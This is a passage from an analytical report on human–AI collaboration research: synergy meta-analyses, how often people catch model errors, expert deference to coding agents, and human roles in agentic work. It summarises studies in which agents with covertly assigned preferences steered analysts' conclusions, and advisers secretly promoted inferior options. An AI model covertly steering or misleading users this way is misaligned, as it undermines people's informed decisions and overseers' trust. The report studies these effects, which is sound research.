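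Synergy, the combination's gain over the better partner alone, depended most on which partner was stronger. It averaged +0.46 when the human did better alone, so on average those combinations also outperformed the AI alone. When the AI did better alone, synergy averaged −0.54, meaning that people made the AI's results worse on average.

One set of experiments in the sample kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

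The rules of the experiments may also contribute. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A person who is better than the AI at the task can avoid any loss by ignoring it, but a person who is worse can only be sure of matching it by always deferring, even when they feel certain that it is wrong.

### AutoAnalysis

*AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 meta-analysis, covers only generative AI, and AI agents carry out most of the review. Vaccaro and colleagues started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For each paper that has passed full review, a search agent collects the papers it cites and the papers that cite it, which brought the pool to 15,495 records. A screening agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts and accepted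 420 papers. It then extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes for each combination of experiment, treatment and outcome. The process repeats on a schedule, with each new search starting from the newly accepted papers.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
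| Joint performance against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Effect sizes that include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Joint performance against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two sets have very few studies in common but show the same pattern. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so the results don't show that synergy has got worse.

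The average gain over the model alone should be somewhat higher than −0.35, because the human was the better partner in some of the 2026 experiments.

### Most experiments never test the model alone

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* include an AI-alone score, and they supply 171 effect sizes. The rest cannot show whether people improve on the model. The −0.35 figure therefore comes from these 54 experiments, while the +0.53 figure draws on all 451.

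Medicine has the same shortage of studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. They could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy, and the resulting interval ranged from a 92% loss to a 33-fold improvement. In studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone.

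Comparing people with and without AI makes sense where law or safety requires a human to decide. But the model-alone arm needs no participants, so it is often the easiest part of an experiment to add. The 54 experiments that include it may be unusual, and probably lean towards short, well-defined tasks, because a question with a known answer is easier to give to a model alone than a month of project work.

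### What seems to make a difference

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of an experiment that are associated with larger or smaller effects. In *AutoAnalysis*, uplift was larger when the AI was the stronger partner. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that synergy was lowest in such cases, because a strong model can help a person more.

In the 2024 results, synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, and +0.19 for creating content such as text or images. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate for creating content rests on 34 effect sizes, and the true value could be zero. In *AutoAnalysis*, the AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creative ones. The difference between task types may therefore partly reflect how well the AI performed relative to people.

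*AutoAnalysis* found that uplift and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The 2024 data provide little evidence on this because only three experiments assigned the parts in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, not significantly different from zero.

All these patterns are exploratory. Nobody assigned tasks or models to experiments at random, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons. By chance alone, about one test in 20 would produce a p-value below 0.05, and the p-value for the link between divided work and synergy was 0.031.

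### How firm is the average loss?

In *AutoAnalysis*, about 94% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between results rather than sampling error. The confidence interval around −0.35 applies only to the average, so a new experiment could easily fall well outside it. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the average loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

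Choosing the better partner after seeing both scores also biases the comparison slightly, because luck inflates whichever score comes out higher. If the two partners and the pair were all equally good, and each solo average came from 50 observations, this bias alone would produce a g of about −0.08, which is too small to account for the whole loss.

The automated pipeline may also have made errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. An auditing agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Even with no errors in a sample of 30, nearly one paper in ten overall could still contain them, and neither check would reveal relevant papers that the search missed.

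The requirement for peer review also delays evidence about new models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) appeared in February 2026 but tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models are much stronger alone. If the 2024 pattern still holds, more experiments would now fall into the group where people make the result worse. But newer models may also be better at explaining their answers and asking for missing facts, so the effect on synergy could go either way.

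### Single decisions and conversations

Many of these experiments differ greatly from a long working session. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Typically, participants attended one session with no practice, completed about 30 trials and never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was unreliable.

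Feedback may matter a lot. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, synergy was −0.31. When they got both, it was +0.30, although that estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No experiment varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so Berger and colleagues treat the link as a correlation. Still, the correlation suggests that some of the average loss comes from how researchers set up the experiments.

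In a conversation, a person can also supply missing facts, ask questions and send work back. Riedl and Weidmann's pairs, who could converse, did better than either partner alone. Bean and colleagues found the opposite. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

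In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95%, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave incomplete information. At least half of the drop in the success rate occurred because users left out of their final answer a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Users could not easily choose the right condition, since only about a third of those the models suggested were correct.

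In this experiment, the model working alone received a complete written case. A patient at home has no such document, so the 60-point gap partly reflects the difficulty of turning symptoms into a description. The result does not show that the model would correctly diagnose 95% of patients without human involvement.

Doctors working from written cases avoid much of that problem. In an earlier trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases but changed how doctors worked with the model. The 70 clinicians pasted in the whole case, and a customised GPT-4 produced its own assessment. When clinicians gave their answer first, the model also compared the two assessments and commented on where they disagreed.

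Clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's assessment and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's main results (90% in the abstract), which was not significantly different from the pairs. The AI clearly helped the clinicians, but the pairs did not outperform it. The gap between doctors with AI and the AI alone was 16 points in the first trial and two to five in the second. The trials had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better procedure can close much of the gap. None of these conversations resembles a day of work with a coding agent, where an early correction can affect everything that follows.

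### Why some pairs still do better

A negative average can include real gains. In the 2024 data, synergy was +0.46 when the human was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. These would average about −0.23 if the human was stronger in roughly three out of ten comparisons. The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* uses seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. If clinicians never change an answer that they and the AI agree on, the pair does better than the AI alone exactly when clinicians who overrule the AI are right more often than wrong.

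| | Knee scans | Colorectal videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Joint | 77% | 80% |
| Clinician overruled the AI and was right | 202 cases | 954 cases |
| Clinician overruled the AI and was wrong | 238 cases | 251 cases |

The pairs achieved synergy in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and overruling it introduced more errors than it corrected. The break-even formula describes the same balance of repairs and damage.

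People can also improve on a model that is stronger than they are. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed a product's stock over many periods. A language model, using a standard ordering formula, recommended how much to order and explained why, and the participant made the final decision. The pairs achieved a normalised profit of 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.482 achieved by the model with the formula but without a person. People with the formula but no language model achieved 0.466.

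Participants often departed from the model's advice just after demand jumped. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The model sometimes also missed that these orders were lost, and participants ordered more than it recommended.

An average gain like this can occur even if no pair of person and model scores higher than its better member would alone. Suppose a model scores 50, half the people score 30 alone, and the other half score 70 alone. If the weaker people copy the model and the stronger people ignore it, the pairs average 60. That is higher than both the model's 50 and the human average of 50, but each pair only matches its better member's score.

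Baek and colleagues tested whether people working with a language model did better than both the person alone and the model alone. For each participant who worked without the model, they took the higher of that person's score and the model's. They then compared the distribution of these scores with that of people who worked with the model. Suppose 70% of the first set of scores are at or below some level, but only 30% of the second set are. Then at least 40% of people must have done better than both alternatives, because copying the model or ignoring it could not alone explain the difference. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of people did better than both, depending on the game, though the estimates are imprecise.

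The gain depended on how the participants shared control with the model. Each participant also played a game in which the model placed the orders and the participant could only offer guidance every four periods. The average score in that game was 0.464, no better than the model achieved alone.

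## How often do people catch a model's mistakes?

Whether a person improves on a model's work depends heavily on how many of its errors they catch, and that share varies. In the most detailed recent study, most participants caught mistakes that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against the data. It had only 20 participants, and few other studies measure detection directly.

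### Four steps to a correction

To correct the agent's mistake in the sales-pipeline session, the analyst had to open the new report (looking), see that Tuesday's total was too low (noticing), work out that refunds carry the original order number (diagnosing), and get the agent to change its rule (acceptance).

Suppose a person looks at 60% of a model's outputs, notices half of the errors in them, correctly diagnoses 80% of those, and gets the model to carry out 90% of the resulting repairs. Although none of these rates is terrible, the person gets only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22%, of the errors fixed. In the review formula, d covers looking and noticing, and r covers diagnosing the error and getting the model to repair it. An experiment that asks people to judge an output skips the first step, so it probably overestimates the catch rate in everyday work, where nobody has to check.

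Even a skilled reviewer can't catch an error in a file they don't open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer had found a possible fault in a paper's code, and an expert commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find it. Errors that are caught may still go unrepaired. In Tanveer's experiment, the model that reviewed its own solutions caught 41 errors but repaired only nine.

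### Missed errors in a data analysis

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company who thought aloud while using a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. As stated in the brief, the dataset does not record who left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

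Without intervention, the agent builds the substitute from the same columns it then uses for prediction. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as having left, then "predict" departures from the number of meetings. Accuracy is around 90% or higher, but only because the model has learned the rule used to create the labels. This fault is called label leakage. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had label leakage in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it.

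Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices by their self-reported data-science skill, not their job title.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Trained a model that had label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage | 2 people | Nobody |
| Could explain which features their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
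| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |

Experts understood their work much better than non-experts did, but the evidence that they avoided the fault more often is very weak. If one more of the experts' models had been faulty, the experts would have had the higher fault rate.

Experts more often left the task unfinished so they could examine the work. Nine participants pasted the brief straight into the agent, and their notebooks averaged 82% for completeness and 51% for validity. The five who explored the data and broke the task into parts averaged 18% for completeness and 65% for validity. Across all participants, those who made more of the decisions themselves tended to finish less (rank correlation −0.59) but understand more (+0.73).

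Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but that finding is less secure. The validity score covers only the stages a person reached, and someone who never trains a model can't introduce leakage into it. When the researchers grouped participants by how well they understood their work, the difference in validity was not statistically significant.

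Expertise did not help people who never looked at the agent's output. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result. Reading the output was not always enough, either. Two novices read much of it, one while admitting that they could not spot any problems, and both scored 38% for validity. Two other participants asked agents to check the work and produced complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage.

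In a separate exercise without AI, participants improved a flawed plan and assessed a flawed notebook. Since they had to examine the material, this exercise comes closer to measuring only whether people notice mistakes. About 70% objected that the analysis had left out everyone who didn't use the software under study. Nobody noticed that a passage discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations were practically zero (−0.005). The text stated the first flaw, but participants had to compare the text with the numbers to find the second.

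The leakage could be found. Two researchers graded the notebooks using a rubric that listed it and scores proposed by a language model. They changed 15 of the 160 proposed scores, mostly because the language model had misjudged whether a notebook's model was valid, sometimes by missing the leakage. Unlike the experts, the graders knew what to look for and did not have to build anything in half an hour. The company normally gave job applicants several days for this task, so the experts might also have caught more with more time.

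### Visible and invisible failures in chats

Chat logs cover far more people, but they contain only what users chose to write. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used language models to label about 27,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. They called a failure visible if the user gave an overt sign of a problem. They use "fluency" to mean skill at working with AI rather than knowledge of the subject. Examples include refining a request over several turns or questioning an answer.

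The table compares the least and most fluent users, after Potts and Sudhof removed two large groups of near-identical chats. The last row is the failure rate multiplied by the invisible share.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Chats with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
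| All chats with only invisible failures | 21% | 14% |

Users noticed some of the remaining failures. Fluent users met more failures, at least partly because they attempted harder tasks, and their conversations were more likely to recover partially. But their conversations were also more likely to contain what Potts and Sudhof call a death spiral, in which the user keeps correcting the model and it keeps returning much the same answer. In those cases the user had noticed the error but could not get the model to fix it.

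Fluency still predicted both success and visible failure after the researchers controlled for task complexity and conversation length. Some of the link with visible failure comes from how the labels are defined, because a user who questions an answer counts as more fluent for doing so, and the same message makes the failure visible. Users may also have noticed an invisible failure and fixed it without saying so, or given up because of it. The visible share therefore counts only failures that users noticed and responded to in writing.

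The conversations date from May 2023 to July 2025, and the models range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, so the failure rates are out of date. In a companion paper, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures in 100,000 chats were invisible. They then replaced the old replies with ones from three frontier models from early 2026. Failures became much less common, but the vast majority were still invisible. No user read the new replies, so this is weak evidence about how people react to newer models' mistakes.

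### Checking a model that is usually right

People who know that a model is usually right have a good reason to accept its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* as a problem for scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions that each had two possible answers. They could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told them that it was right most of the time. Participants gave the probability of each answer before and after the conversation, so the study measures whether people can tell if an answer is right once they have seen it.

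Someone who accepted every answer from this model would score 75%. Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting one means choosing the other. By the break-even formula, a person who rejects 10% of the model's right answers must also reject more than 30% of its wrong ones to score above 75%.

Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, which is possible because only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong.

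In the second study, participants received long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. Researching the answers made both groups more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues point out that people working with the model could have done well without catching its errors through discussion, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy helps only when people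 know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models learn more.

### Following an agent when neither answer is wrong

In a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), fifty practitioners of causal inference (the use of data to estimate what causes what) spent about an hour with Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. The trial is not evidence about missed errors, though it is easy to mistake for it.

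The analysis involved four choices on which competent analysts could disagree. Turner (2026) lists them in *AI advice and expert judgment*, including whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants did not know that it had an assigned preference.

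Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the 86% measures deference and can't be converted into a rate of missed errors, and the other 14% of choices were not corrections. An analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The standard research on overreliance counts cases in which people accept a wrong recommendation, and Herdağdelen and colleagues explain that their trial falls outside it because the trial had no right answer.

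According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, participants in the trial neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions, so there is little sign that they examined those choices at all. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. If people gave up valid objections just as readily, many mistakes they caught would still go uncorrected. But the agent had instructions to back down when the data clearly contradicted it, so people might have held firm more often on matters of fact.

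In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on these four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. KIberblick also reports that an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents have strong leanings too.

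Deference did not obviously make the analyses worse. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the rate of serious flaws in method or code at 6% among analysts who used the agent and 55% among those who did not. However, only 11 people worked without it, and they had chosen to do so, as 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) notes. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

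The low rate of acknowledgement makes it hard to establish a person's contribution by asking them. Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. AI may not be the main reason for the low rate. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an older experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

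Reviewers would have trouble detecting this kind of influence afterwards. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse an immigration dataset. The agents reached opposing conclusions, but 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Reviewers looking for errors won't find one in a defensible choice, even if that choice determines the conclusion.

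People also follow advice when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisers that covertly promoted an inferior option raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions, and most participants still called them helpful. This tests error-catching more directly, but the advice was deliberately misleading and the participants were not professionals working in their own field.

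### Do rarer and subtler errors escape more often?

As a model improves, checking its work turns up fewer errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors in the answers they check will catch about one for every seven answers if the model is right 70% of the time, one for every 40 if it is right 95% of the time, and one for every 200 at 99%. A sensible person would check less often as the model improved, and might also check less carefully. But none of these studies varied how often the model was wrong while keeping its errors equally hard to spot, so they provide no direct evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors just because errors are rarer.

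There is better evidence on whether subtle mistakes are harder to catch. In Ma and colleagues' exercise, the catch rate was 70% for a flaw stated in the text and zero for one that required checking the numbers. Potts and Sudhof found that failures were less likely to be visible on more complex tasks. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so made more mistakes. Stronger models argued for the wrong answer no more often than weaker ones, so the additional mistakes came from how convincing they were. But these models were arguing for assigned answers, and a mistake a model makes without being assigned it may be easier to spot.

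AI reviewers show a similar pattern. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the missed errors by deleting information. People may also have difficulty spotting omissions, since the flaw that everyone missed in Ma and colleagues' exercise was a failure to mention that the analysis had found no relationship.

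There is also evidence that people need not catch a smaller share of mistakes. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong. Fluent users' failures were mostly visible, even though their tasks were harder. Litvak's systems found partly different errors, so a person who runs several could catch errors they would never notice alone. However, Litvak did not count false alarms.

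Even if reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors, fewer errors may get through. If a model is right 70% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, 15 wrong answers in 100 get through. If the model improves to 95%, at most five would get through, so the work would be more reliable than before even if the reviewer caught none of them.

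## What do people still contribute when they work with AI agents?

Catching errors is only one part of working with an agent, and it should matter less as agents make fewer of them. Records of real work suggest that people now contribute mainly by deciding what to do and whether the result is good enough, while agents make most of the decisions about how to do the work. However, these records don't show how the agent would have done if nobody had stepped in, so we can't tell from them how much of the human work was necessary.

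### Who decides what

The largest study of this kind, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (details such as which files to change and which commands to run).

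In the session about the sales pipeline, the analyst made a planning decision when she asked for a nightly check, and the agent made several execution decisions when it wrote the check. Other decisions are harder to attribute. The analyst chose the three-line change over the rewrite, but the agent had come up with both options, so a label that credits only one of them leaves out the other's contribution. The percentages also count a trivial decision as much as one that determines the result.

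Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, trace contributions in more detail, using a method they call CoTrace. A language model first splits every message into small actions and gives each one a role. A "shaper" action proposes a goal, an idea or a requirement, while an "executor" action carries out work. The language model then lists the requirements, meaning the smallest conditions on the result that someone could check separately, and records who created or changed each one. It also judges whether each earlier action influenced a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. Finally, CoTrace adds up the influence scores. For speaker p, role ρ and requirement r, the contribution is

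M(p, ρ, r) = sum of I(a → r) over all of p's actions a that have role ρ

where I(a → r) is the influence of action a on the requirement.

Suppose a user asks for a one-day Manhattan itinerary, the model drafts one with a crowded afternoon, and the user then asks for a rest stop after lunch. If a direct influence scored 1 and an indirect influence 0.5, the user would get 1 for shaping the rest-stop requirement. The model would get 0.5 for execution, because its influence came from writing the draft. Its share of the shaping would be zero, even though its draft prompted the request.

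Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 conversations from five chatbot services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the kind of task, models made 11% to 26% of the shaping contributions and 96% to 99% of the execution contributions. They rarely set the overall goal, but their share grew as goals became more specific. In technical tasks they added constraints and correctness checks that users rarely mentioned, and in data analysis they eventually created more requirements than the users did.

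The 11% to 26% range probably understates how much models influence goals, for the reason the itinerary illustrates. In a sample of 30 user-created requirements, 60% followed from a draft or other material the model had produced.

Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot conversations with logs of people working with agents. They found that agents shaped goals less than chatbots did, even though agents act more independently.

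| Task | Share of requirements that the chatbot created | Share that the agent created |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The two sets of logs came from different people doing different tasks, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. The gap may therefore have little to do with agents themselves. But it fits the pattern in the Claude Code sessions, where users of a newer agent still made most of the planning decisions.

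### What a knowledgeable user adds

In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic also had a model rate how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. The rating reflects knowledge of the subject rather than programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must follow counts as an expert. The table compares sessions of the same kind, subject, estimated value and month. "Verified" success requires hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests.

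| | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the benefit comes from having a working knowledge of the subject, and experts gain little more. A programming background matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

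Some of the gap between novices and others may come from how Anthropic measured it. The expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify, so someone who asks for tests will tend to get a higher rating. That person is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. A session that goes smoothly may also make its user look more expert. The looser measure, at least partial success, depends less on evidence like passing tests and still shows a gap of about 15 points, so knowledge of the subject probably does help.

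The Claude Code data are better evidence that knowledgeable users get an agent to a result they accept than that the result is correct. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, experts did little better than novices at avoiding label leakage, and nobody whose model had the fault noticed it. A classifier reading their transcripts could easily have recorded a success, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

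### Why fewer interventions may not mean less need

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At least part of the reason is probably that the agent improved and needed less help.

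However, the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while the intervention figure is an average per session. The two measures may also overlap. Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic's later report *When AI builds itself* counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. If the earlier study used the same rule, any fall in corrections would have automatically raised the success rate.

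There is a more basic difficulty with counting interventions. Suppose a session has N moments at which a human message would improve the result. The person speaks up at a share s of them, and also sends u messages that make no difference. Then

interventions = N × s + u

Only N measures how much the agent needs the person. With invented numbers, the same fall could have happened in quite different ways:

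| | Moments when help is useful (N) | Share the person acts on (s) | Messages that make no difference (u) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 6 | 80% | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| December, if the agent improved | 3.5 | 80% | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| December, if the person only became more trusting | 6 | 50% | 0.3 | 3.3 |

In the bottom row, the agent needs as much help as before but gets less. The rise in success makes this unlikely to explain everything, but a mixture of the two explanations would also fit.

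Trust seems to change how people supervise. Among Claude Code users inside and outside Anthropic, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead watch for problems. Whether human involvement appears to rise or fall with experience therefore depends on whether one counts interruptions or approvals.

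The interface also affects how involved people are. Claude Code asks users to approve every action unless they change the settings, so some of the approvals by new users result more from the default than from anything about the agent. In data from other companies' software built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so the lower figure presumably doesn't mean that complex tasks need less human help.

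People also change which tasks they hand over. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, but if better models were the only cause, we would expect jumps at each release. The stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people came back from holiday with different work. These changes explain the decline more easily than a sudden loss of model ability does.

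Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has changed even more. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, estimates that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Longer tasks give people more occasions to intervene, while running several agents leaves them less attention for each. Either could change how often people intervene even if the agent stayed the same.

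Many interruptions are not corrections. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The largest group, 32%, provided missing technical context or corrections, which differ greatly as evidence of the model's ability. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. The number of human messages also depends on how often the agent asks for input. Claude Code often stops to offer a choice between approaches or to ask for a password, and an agent that guessed instead would receive fewer messages without being more capable.

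### Can a model choose the next step?

If people mostly contribute planning, it matters whether a model could plan as well as they do. Anthropic tested part of this using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the evaluators found a moment when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

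Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time.

The choice of moments strongly favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges. All 129 were points where the researcher was known to have done badly, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of being better. Hindsight also favours the models, because the judge had a record of the detour caused by the researcher's choice but no record of the model's suggestion going wrong, since nobody had tried it.

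Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge did not simply prefer whatever a model wrote, and that the result depends heavily on which moments are selected. Suppose a share s of all decisions are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moves. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would be better in 0.64s + 0.20(1 − s) of cases. That exceeds one half only if researchers take a wrong turn at more than about 68% of their decisions.

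The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because the test used the same moments and the same kind of judge for both models. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The test also suggests that a model that is still a worse planner overall could give a researcher a useful second opinion when their own judgement fails, provided they can recognise the better suggestion without hindsight.

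### Who had the ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Each record comes with its code and a description of the idea, so contributions are unusually easy to trace. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Claude Code to help classify the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

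METR graded the ideas by how hard they would have been to think of. Updating a software library was "shallow", an adaptation that required expertise was "moderate", and a novel idea was "deep". A "breakthrough" also had to spread widely, as Muon did. Muon is a training method from the speedrun that developers later used in much larger models. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR graded none of the ideas behind them as deep or a breakthrough.

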